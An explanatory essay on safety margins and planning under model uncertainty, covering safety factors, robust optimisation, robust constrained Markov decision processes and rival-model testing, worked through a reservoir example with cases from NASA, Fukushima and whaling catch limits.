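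Many engineers have wanted to replace safety factors with direct calculations of risk. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that capacity divided by load is a random quantity, so a single safety factor can only mark the mean or another typical point of its distribution, and that engineers should state the probability of failure instead. Su (1961), in *Philosophical Aspects of Structural Design*, also wants statistics to determine what counts as safe. The three structures with the same factor of 1.5 support this view well, because an engineer who knew the standard deviations would be foolish to treat the structures as equally safe.

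Vrouwenvelder gives a version that tries to include doubt about the model. Engineers seldom have enough data to measure probabilities as long-run frequencies, so he treats them as degrees of belief. That lets an engineer combine random variation and lack of knowledge in one calculation and revise the result after each inspection. He says this should in principle account for every uncertainty. But he warns that an analyst may forget an important mechanism, and notes that current practice still adds other protections, such as designing structures to be robust.

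Hansson doubts that calculation could ever be sufficient. According to the standard accounts he cites, safety factors guard against higher loads or worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are mistakes in the theory or its use, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

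Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives such a low chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

An analyst can include the chance that the model is wrong in the risk calculation. The reservoir operator can do this by giving model B some probability. If it is 1 per cent, the total risk of overflow at 85 m is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 93, or about 1.5 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the total is about 5.2 per cent. The result depends mainly on the probability of B, which the operator has no good way to measure, and it still leaves out any mechanism that nobody has listed.

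Engineers and managers have sometimes produced very unreliable risk estimates. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. Feynman observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. In a trial calculation presented in 2006, TEPCO estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 m at Fukushima Daiichi once every 100,000 to one million years. The company did not treat this as the actual frequency, and a much higher tsunami struck five years later. That tsunami is strong evidence against the estimate, though one event cannot prove it wrong.

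*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and estimating how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, though, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had proposed a compromise in which the engineer sets an allowable risk and combines it with a separate factor for incomplete knowledge.

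The case for keeping safety factors is convincing, but they protect against fewer unknown dangers than their name may suggest. Hansson himself says that a factor typically guards against one particular mechanism, and that engineers may use different factors for different mechanisms. Extra strength or height helps against an unknown mechanism only if it happens to be the kind of reserve that mechanism uses up. The Onagawa plant's height protected it from a tsunami that its first assessment had not foreseen, but static strength did not protect the Tacoma bridge. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* treats these rules as methods for deciding on incomplete data, not as the standard for a right decision, so a design that meets its required factor can still be unsafe.

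The danger was at least partly foreseeable in all three accidents. Wind had destroyed lighter suspension bridges, gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and TEPCO had calculated a flood as high as the real one. All three seem to fit Vrouwenvelder's category of hazards that people know in principle but fail to recognise or choose to ignore. A larger safety factor is a crude defence against such hazards when somebody could have included them in the model.

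### How a margin gets used up

An optimiser whose model includes a safety margin may use up that margin to increase the objective. Suppose the reservoir's owners raise the dam by 5 m to make the town safer and enter the new height in the optimiser's model. The optimiser then stores another 5 m of water, and the risk of overflow does not change. The extra height protects the town only if the limit in the calculation stays at 100 m. Hansson gives the example of drivers with better brakes, who have driven faster or braked later.

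People can also reduce a margin gradually, by taking each success as evidence that they need less of it. If the reservoir operator cuts the margin from 5 m to 3 m, the risk of overflow under A rises from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent per flood. The reservoir still has a 71 per cent chance of getting through the next five floods without an overflow, after which a further cut may look reasonable.

Feynman describes this happening with the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that two sample engines had to run for twice the certified time without failure. The FAA counts a cracked blade as a failure. Then an inspection found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. The previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, had found no cracks, so a factor of two would have meant a limit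 of about 550 seconds. Defenders of the new limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, because half of that, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Widening the margin on one limit can also push a system closer to another limit, or past it. Hansson's *Safety Factors* gives the example of trees, which survive storms better with thicker stems but may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours. At Tacoma, engineers considered streamlining the deck. Ammann and colleagues found no conclusive evidence about how this would have affected the vertical motion, but some evidence that it would have made the bridge less stable against twisting.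 A coastal nuclear plant has to cope with low water as well as high, because the sea can draw back during a tsunami and interrupt the supply of cooling water. An intake placed higher to avoid flooding would run dry sooner. And if the town below the reservoir needs at least 80 m of stored water, the operator cannot also keep the 13 m margin that model B requires.

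## Holding a limit in the worst case over a set of models

The operator can list the models that might be true and require the plan to stay within the limit under all of them. The list then determines the safety margin, so the operator doesn't have to choose its size directly.

### The robust counterpart

The uncertainty set, U, is the collection of models against which the plan must keep the limit. The robust counterpart of a constrained problem is

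maximise f(x) subject to g(x, m) ≤ 0 for every m in U.

A limit holds for every model in U exactly when it holds for the worst one, so the constraint is the same as max g(x, m) ≤ 0, with the maximum taken over U. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed this approach in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* for limits that tolerate no violation. One of their examples is a chemical plant, which cannot use more of a component than it has extracted from its raw materials. They argue that the usual probabilistic methods, which allow a violation with a penalty or with a small probability, treat a hard limit as a soft one. The robust counterpart requires specifying which models are in U, but not how probable each one is.

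For the reservoir, suppose U contains models A (rain only) and B (rain with snowmelt), and the limit is a 1 per cent risk of overflow. The highest permitted level is 85.35 m under A and 77.35 m under B, so the robust plan sets the level at 77.35 m. Compared with planning on A alone, the operator gives up 8 m of water, or about 9 per cent of revenue, but the risk under B falls from about 95 per cent to 1 per cent. Bertsimas and Sim (2001) named this kind of loss the "price of robustness".

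Here the operator could have planned on B alone, because B is worse than A at every water level. Usually, though, the worst model depends on the plan. For example, one model might have a mean surge of 12 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, and another a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 4 m. The first gives the higher risk when the reservoir has less than 14 m of room, and the second when it has more. The operator then can't identify the worst model before choosing a plan, so the calculation has to include both models.

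### One linear constraint

With infinitely many models in the set, checking them one at a time is impossible. For a linear constraint, though, a little algebra often replaces them all with a single formula. Suppose a ship can carry a total weight b, and x_j is the quantity of item j on board. The recorded weight of item j is w_j, but the true weight may differ from it by up to e_j. Write the true weight as w_j + e_j u_j, where u_j is an error between −1 and 1. The limit is then

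Σ w_j x_j + Σ e_j u_j x_j ≤ b.

The first sum is the estimated weight and the second is the effect of the errors. The robust counterpart replaces the second sum with its largest possible value, which depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

A box lets every error take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the others do. In the worst case all the errors are as harmful as possible, which gives

Σ w_j x_j + Σ e_j |x_j| ≤ b.

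Allen Soyster proposed a method of this kind in 1973. It gives complete protection as long as the error bounds are right.

An ellipsoid limits the errors jointly, by requiring Σ u_j² ≤ Ω². One error can be large only if the others are small. For a given total size, the errors do most harm when they are in proportion to the terms they multiply, e_j x_j, and the constraint becomes

Σ w_j x_j + Ω √(Σ e_j² x_j²) ≤ b.

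If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of breaking this constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is about 1 per cent when Ω is 3.03. For a cargo of 100 items whose weights may each be wrong by up to 1 kg, the box reserves 100 kg for errors. The ellipsoid reserves 30.3 kg, because independent errors mostly cancel.

The ellipsoid may contain none of the errors that could really occur. If each of the 100 items is either exactly 1 kg too heavy or exactly 1 kg too light, Σ u_j² is always 100, far above Ω², which is 9.2. Every possible outcome is outside the set, yet the ship still keeps within its limit at least 99 per cent of the time. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point this out. "Safe for every model in the set" can therefore mean two different things. An engineer who uses a box believes the truth is in the set, whereas an ellipsoid like this one is a way to obtain a probability,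 and its protection depends on the errors being independent.

### A budget for errors

Bertsimas and Sim use a parameter Γ (gamma), the error budget, to limit how many of the numbers can be wrong. The plan must stay within the limit when any Γ of the items have their maximum weight and the rest have their recorded weight. The reserve is therefore the sum of the Γ largest values of e_j |x_j|. When Γ is zero, the engineer trusts the records completely, and when Γ equals n, the number of uncertain items, the method is the same as the box. Γ need not be a whole number. A budget of 24.3 allows 24 full errors and one more at three tenths of its maximum.

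There are far too many ways of choosing 24 items out of 100 to write a constraint for each. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this with linear programming duality, which turns a maximum into a minimum with the same value. The reserve equals the smallest value of

Γz + Σ p_j, where z + p_j ≥ e_j |x_j| for every j, and z and p_j are never negative.

The optimiser can choose z and the p_j along with the cargo, so the problem remains linear. It also stays manageable when some variables must be whole numbers, whereas the square root in the ellipsoid's formula makes such problems harder.

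More than Γ of the n uncertain numbers may be wrong. If their errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, which is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. To keep the risk below 1 per cent by the sharper bound, Γ has to be 8.2 for 10 uncertain numbers, 24.3 for 100 and 105 for 2,000, so it falls from 82 per cent of the numbers to about 5 per cent. With five uncertain numbers, the engineer has to protect against errors in all five.

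One of their experiments is a cargo problem with 200 items and a weight limit of 4,000. The items have randomly chosen recorded weights of 20 to 29 and values of 16 to 77. Each item's true weight may differ from its recorded weight by up to 10 per cent. Without protection against these errors, the best cargo is worth 5,592.

| Error budget Γ | Chance of overloading is at most | Value of cargo | Value lost |
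|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Every item | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Reducing the risk to about half of one per cent lowers the value by 1.54 per cent, less than a third of the loss under complete protection. The benefit of accepting some risk was much smaller on PILOT4, the linear program whose solution violated its constraints so badly in the NETLIB study. With errors of up to 2 per cent, complete protection made the objective 7.1 per cent worse, and accepting a risk of 2.3 per cent reduced this only to 6.9 per cent. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain numbers, so there are few errors to cancel each other out.

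The small loss of value in the cargo problem depends on the errors being independent. If a faulty scale recorded weights so that every item was 10 per cent heavier than its recorded weight, a full cargo planned with Γ at 36.8 would be 7 or 8 per cent over the limit, despite the stated 0.57 per cent risk of exceeding it. Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for errors with shared causes, in which Γ counts causes instead of items. With a single cause, the only safe Γ is 1, which is complete protection again. A mechanism missing from a model, such as snowmelt, tends to be a shared cause of errors.

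### Decisions in sequence

The reservoir operator really makes a series of decisions, releasing water week by week. The constrained Markov decision process described earlier assumes that the operator knows the transition rule, P. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the operator knows only that P belongs to a set 𝒫. The problem is to find a policy π that will

maximise min E_P[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to max E_P[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

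where both the minimum and the maximum run over the rules P in 𝒫. The operator judges the reward by the rule that makes it lowest and the cost by the rule that makes it highest. If there are several costs, each has its own worst case.

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular. To see what this means, imagine an opponent, by convention called nature, who picks the transition rule to do as much damage as possible. In a rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state and action, and a choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere. This allows the operator to work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary decision process. If V(s′) is the worst-case value of being in state s′, the worst-case value of taking action a in state s is

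Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with a small, separate minimisation for each state and action. Without an assumption of this kind, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard even when there are no limits, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The drawback of rectangularity is that nature can combine bad events that could never happen together. Suppose that the snow above the reservoir melts in one of ten weeks and adds 8 m of water, but nobody knows which week. In a rectangular set, nature can melt the snow in all ten weeks and add 80 m. The operator can prevent this by including the remaining snow in the state, so that the model allows no melt once the snow has gone. This works only for links that somebody has thought of, and it makes the problem bigger. Ma and colleagues also mention work by Shie Mannor and others on sets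 that link nature's choices, which lead to less cautious decisions but are harder to compute with.

### Two worst models at once

Multipliers can fail because the transition rule that is worst for the reward may not be the worst for the limit. Ma and colleagues prove this with a two-state system, which can be pictured as a machine that is either at work or in service. The machine earns 1 for each step at work. The operator can call a mechanic, who comes with a probability somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. If the mechanic comes, the machine spends one step in service and then returns to work. With γ at 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before. The limit requires a minimum total of service.

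Service interrupts the earnings, so the reward is lowest if the mechanic comes 75 per cent of the time, while the limit is hardest to meet if the mechanic comes 25 per cent of the time. A robust calculation assumes both rates, although no single mechanic could come at both.

Suppose a policy must provide a total of at least 0.1 in service. (Ma and colleagues set the requirement at 1 in their calculation, but no policy can reach that.) Never calling the mechanic earns 2 and provides no service. Always calling earns 1.45 in the worst case and provides at least 0.22. The best permitted policy calls 42 per cent of the time, which earns 1.727 and provides exactly 0.1.

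With a multiplier λ, the score is earnings + λ(service − 0.1). Never calling scores highest if λ is below about 2.45, and always calling scores highest if λ is above that. At 2.45 these two policies tie at 1.755, but the correct policy scores only 1.727. In Szepesvári's example, where the system could stay or move right, a suitable multiplier made the correct policy tie with the others, but no multiplier does so here. An optimiser using this score picks a policy that either breaks the limit or earns 16 per cent less than it could.

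The difference arises because a policy that randomises at every step can match any average of two other policies' results under a single known transition rule, but may fall short of that average under two worst cases at once. Ma and colleagues describe a way round this by Zhang and others, who let the system choose at random among fixed policies once, at the start. In the machine example, choosing the policy of always calling with a probability of 45 per cent, and the policy of never calling otherwise, does earn 1.755, with an average of 0.1 for service. But 55 per cent of machines never get service, and the operator knows which ones from the first step.

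Because of the mismatch, the usual proof that algorithms with a multiplier succeed no longer applies. Ma and colleagues add that the mismatch doesn't prove that every such algorithm must fail.

### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Their own algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), published in August 2025, uses no multipliers. It turns the objective into another limit, with a threshold that rises as the policy improves. Both papers on these algorithms write a limit as a minimum amount of something good, like the service above, so a higher value is safer. Each round of RRPO goes as follows.

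1. Estimate the worst-case value of the current policy for the reward and for every limit, each under its own worst transition rule.
2. If any limit falls short by more than a tolerance δ, change the policy to improve that limit and ignore the reward for this round.
3. If the limits are satisfied but the reward is more than δ below its threshold, change the policy to improve the reward.
4. If everything is within tolerance, save the policy and set the reward threshold to what it earns.

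The algorithm changes the policy by multiplying each action's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the action's worst-case value, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. As published, step 4 does not change the policy, so a working program presumably also changes it there to increase reward. An earlier algorithm, CRPO, similarly alternated between meeting limits and increasing reward, but it kept no record of its best permitted policy and could oscillate near a limit.

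The guarantee is that after T rounds the saved policy is close to the best permitted one. Most of the remaining gap in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but one part never shrinks:

4ℓc / (1 − γ)².

Here c is the greatest distance between any two transition rules in the set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ℓ measures how much a change in the rule affects where the system spends its time. Ma and colleagues omitted this term from their first version and added it after readers found an error in the proof. The tolerance δ must exceed the same amount, so the guarantee allows a larger breach when the models differ more.

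In their experiments γ is 0.99, which makes the leftover term 40,000ℓc. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 100, so with ℓ at 1 the guarantee is vacuous unless c is below 0.0025. Models A and B of the surge are about 0.95 apart on the same scale as c. The theorem may be useful for small doubts about transition probabilities, but it isn't useful for structural doubts like the one about snow.

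The proof also assumes that, under every policy and its worst transition rule, the system visits every state with at least some minimum probability. Starting runs in random states can satisfy this assumption in a simulator, but a real reservoir would have to visit every state too, including those in which the town is flooded.

The experiments went better than the theorem suggests. In the first, a simulated agent had to reach a target on a small grid without hitting obstacles or leaving the board. It trained on a grid where every move went as intended, and was then tested where one move in five slipped. RRPO learned a longer path that stayed clear of the obstacles, while CRPO, which has no protection against model error, learned the shortest path and risked hitting them. In the second, a car had to get up a hill without speeding. Both algorithms kept the limit under normal gravity, but when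 gravity was 20 per cent stronger, RRPO broke it much less than CRPO. In the third, a simulated robot had to run within an energy limit. A robust method without limits ran fastest but used too much energy. RRPO and a robust method with multipliers both kept the limit, and RRPO did better.

These are small tests, each averaged over three runs. In the car experiment, Ma and colleagues chose the size of the uncertainty set by hand from five values between 0.00001 and 0.001. The car was overcautious if the set was too large, and behaved as if it had no protection if the set was too small. They could judge the right size because they knew what disturbance was coming. An operator who doesn't know how wrong the model is can't choose the size this way.

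### Keeping track of the remaining budget

RRPO looks for a policy that depends only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that such policies can be worse than ones that also remember how much of the limit the system has already met. In its example, the system first receives either one unit of reward or one unit of safety at random. It then reaches a final state where it can choose one unit of either. The limit requires an average of at least one unit of safety, even in the worst case.

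A policy with a memory takes whichever unit it lacks at the second step, so it always ends with one of each, whatever the chances at the first step. Without a memory, the system has to choose safety at the second step with some fixed probability q. Suppose the chance of landing on safety at the first step is between 40 and 60 per cent. To keep the limit when the chance is 40 per cent, q must be at least 0.6. If q is 0.6 and the chance is 60 per cent, the system gets an average of 0.4 units of reward at each step, or 0.8 in all. The loss of 0.2 comes entirely from model uncertainty. If the chance were known to be 50 per cent, q could be 0.5 and the system would average one unit of each.

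Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state. This is the total required, b, minus the amount collected so far. They prove that no further memory is necessary. Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it draws samples from a simulator, estimates the transition probabilities and puts an uncertainty set around the estimate. It then calculates the worst-case reward and worst-case safety for every possible remaining budget, and solves a small linear program to find the mixture of actions with the most reward that still meets the limit.

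Samples never give the probabilities exactly, and an unlucky estimate could make the truly best policy look as if it broke the limit. To avoid ruling it out, the algorithm relaxes the limit by ε for every step that remains. With H steps, |S| states and |A| actions, a number of samples proportional to

|S| |A| H⁵ / ε²,

apart from a logarithmic factor, is then enough to ensure with high probability that the policy's worst-case reward is within ε of the best and that it misses the limit by at most ε. For six states, two actions, ten steps and an ε of 0.1, the expression comes to 120 million, before the constant and the logarithm. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 32. For one common type of uncertainty set, the bound also grows with the inverse square of the smallest transition probability, which is awkward for a limit that guards against rare events.

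For a hard limit, this slack is in the wrong direction, because it permits small breaches to protect the reward from sampling error. A designer could correct for this by requiring b + ε at the start, since missing that by ε still leaves b. This would reduce the reward somewhat, and there might be no policy that meets the stricter requirement.

A more serious problem is that when no action can meet the remaining budget, the algorithm drops the limit and takes the action with the most reward. Ganguly and Ghosh argue that the system will almost never reach such a state, but they assume that the true transition rule is in the uncertainty set. If it isn't, an unexpected flood could use up the reservoir's whole allowance, and the controller would then store as much water as possible. Choosing the action with the smallest shortfall would be a much better fallback.

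Remembering the budget also helps with hard limits. The state then records what has happened in the current run, so the method can limit the probability that any one run falls short.

Ganguly and Ghosh tested the algorithm on a six-island swimming task and on randomly generated decision problems. On the swimming task, its policies always stayed within the limit, and it needed fewer iterations to reach about the same reward as a version of CRPO, RRPO's predecessor, adapted to use worst-case values. On the random problems, its policies mostly stayed within the limit, and the rival methods did so less well.

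### Outside the set

These guarantees hold only for models in the uncertainty set. At 77.35 m, the reservoir has room for a surge of 22.65 m. If a landslide could raise the average surge to 24 m, with the same standard deviation of 2 m, about 75 per cent of such events would overflow the dam. The robust plan would still have done better than the plan for A, but only because both dangers require empty space in the reservoir.

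Even a small mistake in drawing the boundary matters, because the robust plan's risk under B is exactly the 1 per cent allowed. If the average surge with snowmelt is really 20 m instead of 18 m, the risk is 9 per cent.

Making the set larger makes the plan more cautious. Adding a model with an average surge of 40 m would lower the water to 55.35 m, whether the operator thought that model had a 10 per cent chance of being true or one in a million. An operator who kept adding models that they couldn't quite rule out would end up with an empty reservoir, as under strict priority.

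The shape of the set can also make a plan too cautious. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which an investor divides one dollar among 150 shares. Average returns run from 15 to 20 per cent, and the shares with higher returns are riskier. If the set is a box, it includes the case where all 150 shares do as badly as possible in the same year, which practically never happens if they are independent. The robust plan then puts everything into the safest share, which returns 15 per cent on average and 12.7 per cent at worst. If the set is an ellipsoid, the robust plan spreads the money over all the shares. In 3,600 simulations, this plan averaged about 18 per cent and never returned less than 11 per cent.

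There may also be no plan that works under every model in the set. This happens with any set that includes B when the town needs 80 m of stored water, because no plan works under B alone. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that the robust problem can have no solution even when every model in the set has one. Their example amounts to buying one unit of a material from two suppliers, in any mixture, when a supplier is acceptable only if its quality is at least 1. Each supplier's quality is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the two qualities always add up to 2. Every model therefore has at least one acceptable supplier, but each supplier is unacceptable under some model, so no order is safe under all the models.

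Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that this cannot happen if the uncertainty in each constraint is separate from the uncertainty in the others and the possible plans are bounded. The supplier example violates the first condition, because when one supplier's quality is low, the other's is high. The buyer could always place a safe order after testing a sample from either supplier, but the robust counterpart requires the buyer to order before the test.

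## Checking one plan against rival models

The robust counterpart builds every model into the optimisation, which is practical when the models share the same equations and differ only in the numbers. Rival models often have different equations and different variables, and some are large simulators that an engineer can run but cannot rewrite as a constraint. The operator can still test a plan on them:

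1. List the rival models, including any that would be inconvenient if true.
2. Compute the best plan on one of them, the nominal model.
3. Run that plan under every model and record how often it breaches each limit.
4. Revise the plan and repeat, until a plan passes or it becomes clear that none can.

Like the robust counterpart, this check doesn't require probabilities for the models. It also shows which model a plan fails under, so the operator knows what to investigate.

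### Three models of the reservoir

We now add a third model, C, to models A (rain only, with an average surge of 10 m) and B (rain with snowmelt, 18 m). In C, a drought follows and there is no flood. The town then runs out of water unless the reservoir holds at least 80 m at the start, and a second hard limit is that the town must not run out.

| Water level | Overflow under A | Overflow under B | Town runs dry under C |
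|---|---|---|---|
| 85.35 m | 1% | 95% | No |
| 80 m | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% | No |
| 77.35 m | 1 in 8 billion | 1% | Yes |

The best plan for A fails badly under B. Lowering the water to 77.35 m fixes this, but the town then runs dry under C. No level passes all three tests, because B requires 77.35 m or less and C requires 80 m or more. The operator could get a passing plan by deleting B or C from the list, but the lack of one is not evidence against either model.

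One way out is to create a new physical option. If engineers raise the dam by 2.65 m, the operator can keep the water at 80 m and still have the 22.65 m of room that B requires. A pipeline from a neighbouring valley might also work, because the town would need less water in store. An optimiser that chooses only the water level can't find these solutions, so somebody has to think of them.

Another option is to rank the limits. If a flood would kill people and a drought would mean rationing, the operator can keep the water at 77.35 m and arrange for rationing in case C is true. Someone who ranked the limits the other way would fill the reservoir to 80 m and accept a 16 per cent risk of overflow under B. Either way, one of the limits is no longer hard, so the people who set the limits should choose between them, preferably before the emergency.

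The operator may also be able to learn which model applies before fixing the level. If a survey of the hills can distinguish B from C, the operator can set the level at 77.35 m when the survey finds deep snow and at 80 m otherwise. This rule passes under all three models, but it works only if the survey is reliable and leaves enough time to change the level.

### Combining results from several models

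Economists faced this problem in the 1980s. Becker, Dwolatzky, Karakitsos and Rustem published *The simultaneous use of rival models in policy optimization* in 1986. Rustem cites that article in *A constrained min-max algorithm for rival models of the same economic system* (1992) and explains that one model was not enough because rival theories of the economy had produced rival models, each a large system of equations, and economists generally could not use the data to rule out all but one.

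Rustem's algorithm looks for the policy x with the lowest cost under its worst model:

minimise over x the maximum over i of Jᵢ(x),

where Jᵢ(x) is the cost of the policy under model i. Rustem describes this as a way of pooling the models. The connection is that a weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, so the worst model's cost is also the highest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce. The weights come from the calculation and have nothing to do with how plausible each model is. The algorithm also allows only equality constraints, which leaves out a limit such as "inflation must not exceed 5 per cent".

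Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné (2009), in *Economic Policy when Models Disagree*, criticise both averaging and worst-case planning. In their example, a government can spend an amount x, between 0 and 1, on making the economy less volatile. One model predicts high average wealth with large swings, and the other predicts lower wealth with small swings. Suppose the policy is worth 7 + 2x under the volatile model and 8 − 0.5x under the calm one. A weighted average of two straight lines is also a straight line, so averaging nearly always leads to spending everything or nothing. With equal weights, the best choice is x = 1, which is worth 9 under the volatile model but only 7.5 under the calm one.

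The worst-case policy is x = 0.4, worth 7.8 under both models. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné think worst-case policies like this may be too cautious. In the example, moving from 0.4 to 1 would gain 1.2 if the volatile model is right and lose only 0.3 if the calm one is.

They propose asking how much policymakers would pay to escape their present forecasts, and looking for a policy whose results are worth at least that much. This doesn't require probabilities for the models or agreement on a single starting model. It assumes that a policy-making committee wants results acceptable to all its members, so a policy that does very badly under even one member's model cannot get a positive assessment. This seems right for a hard limit, and the reservoir table follows the same principle, since failing under any one model is enough to rule a plan out.

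A third rule, minimax regret, picks the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest. A plan's regret under a model is the gap between what it achieves and the best any plan could have achieved under that model. To compare the rules on the reservoir, we again score each level as revenue minus 75 times the probability of overflow, and leave out the drought.

| Rule | Water level | Overflow under A | Overflow under B |
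|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 77.35 m | practically never | 1% |
| Weighted average, equal weights | 78.0 m | practically never | 2% |
| Minimax regret | 79.5 m | practically never | 11% |
| Weighted average, 1% weight on B | 85.3 m | 1% | 95% |

Using minimax regret leads to a water level of 79.5 m rather than 77.35 m, because the lower level would lose revenue if A is true. At 79.5 m, the score is about 5.1 below the best possible under each model, but the risk under B is ten times the accepted 1 per cent. The weighted average depends heavily on the weight given to B.

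In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models of the Parameters*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues set out these rules for sequences of decisions and add a percentile rule. For each policy, this rule finds the highest value that the policy reaches or exceeds under models with a stated share of the total weight, such as 99 per cent. It then picks the policy for which that value is highest. With a 99 per cent share, the operator can ignore snow altogether if B has a weight of 1 per cent.

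They also consider a shortcut that averages the models' parameters and plans with the result. For the reservoir, with equal weights, this means planning for an average surge of 14 m, which neither model predicts. The highest level with a 1 per cent risk of overflow under the averaged model is 81.35 m. Under B, the reservoir would overflow from that level in 37 per cent of floods.

In tests on a machine-maintenance problem, Steimle and colleagues found that when the models were similar, the shortcut was often nearly as good as the best weighted policy, and the choice of rule mattered little. Both the rule and the use of the shortcut mattered more when the models differed widely. The tested models differed only in their numerical values, but a missing mechanism such as snowmelt can also make two models differ widely, so both choices probably matter for structural uncertainty too.

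It seems best to apply every hard limit under every model first, and to use averages or regret only to compare revenue among the plans that pass. Under models A and B, levels up to 77.35 m pass. Of these, 77.35 m is best by every rule, because revenue rises with the level under both models.

### Searching a long list of models

With thousands of models, planning against all of them at once may take too long. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes a method that starts with one model and adds others only as needed. It first finds the best policy for the starting model, then searches the full set for the model under which that policy earns least. If the policy earns about as much there as predicted, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the new model to its list, computes a policy from the whole list and searches again.

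In the reservoir example, a version of this method that checked the limit would start with model A and plan for 85.35 m. The search would then find model B, under which that plan breaks the limit, and the next plan would be for 77.35 m. That plan would not break the limit under any model in the set, so the search would end.

The method assumes that one model stays true throughout, so the same snow cannot melt every week, as it could with the imaginary opponent. Its weak point is the search for the worst model. If the search misses that model and returns one already on the list, the method can stop too early.

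AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes a related method for a system that cannot fully observe its surroundings and does not know which model is true. In its example, a robot must reach a goal without knowing where a rock lies in its path. The algorithm repeatedly finds the rock position that is worst for the current controller and adjusts the controller to cope with it. It can handle more than 100,000 models by exploiting what they have in common. In simulations, its controllers also did better than several alternatives in environments not used in training.

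Performance in new environments is a useful check, because a planner that keeps revising a plan until it passes on the listed models may only be exploiting errors in those models. The large number of models is less reassuring because they all share the same structure. A hundred thousand models that place a stationary rock in different positions still don't cover the case where the rock moves.

### Whaling limits tested on simulated whales

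The International Whaling Commission used rival models to test a rule for setting catches. The rule responds to new surveys, so a simulation has to include the surveys and the catch decisions as well as the whales. Fisheries scientists call this approach management strategy evaluation. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*, the Commission's Scientific Committee tested various procedures on simulated populations and in 1991 chose one that Cooke proposed.

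Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, explain how it works. The rule uses past catches and survey estimates to work out the present number of whales, P, the stock's productivity, μ, and its present size as a fraction of its original size, D. If these were known exactly, the catch limit would be

0 if D ≤ 0.54, and 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D > 0.54.

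The rule allows no catch when the stock is at or below 54 per cent of its original size. For a stock of 10,000 whales at 74 per cent of its original size, with μ at 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 10,000, or 120 whales. Above the threshold the catch rises gradually, so a small error in D near 0.54 leads to only a small catch.

In practice the rule has only a probability distribution for D, μ and P, and therefore for the catch limit, so it sets the limit at a chosen percentile of that distribution. In some trials this was about the 52nd percentile, so the catch was zero whenever the rule gave a probability of at least 52 per cent that the stock was at or below the threshold. The rule also treats the survey errors as four times their estimated size, which makes it respond less to any one survey.

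The rule's internal model tracks the number of whales but not their age or sex. The simulated stock includes both, and its fertility depends on the number of mature whales. The simulation generates a survey, usually every five years, and the rule uses it to set a catch. The simulation then removes that many whales and advances one year. The rule's model is therefore wrong in every trial, so this is a better test than running the rule on its own model.

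Aldrin and colleagues ran some thirty trials, most of them 100 times each. The initial stock was usually 99, 60 or 30 per cent of the number the environment could support, and its maximum sustainable yield was usually 1 or 4 per cent a year. Other trials introduced specific errors and shocks:

- surveys that were 50 per cent too high or too low;
- historical records that contained only half the true catch;
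- sudden events that halved the population, on average once every 50 years;
- an environment whose capacity for whales doubled or halved over a century;
- surveys only every ten years.

They included some scenarios that they considered only marginally plausible, because those might reveal a risk of severe depletion.

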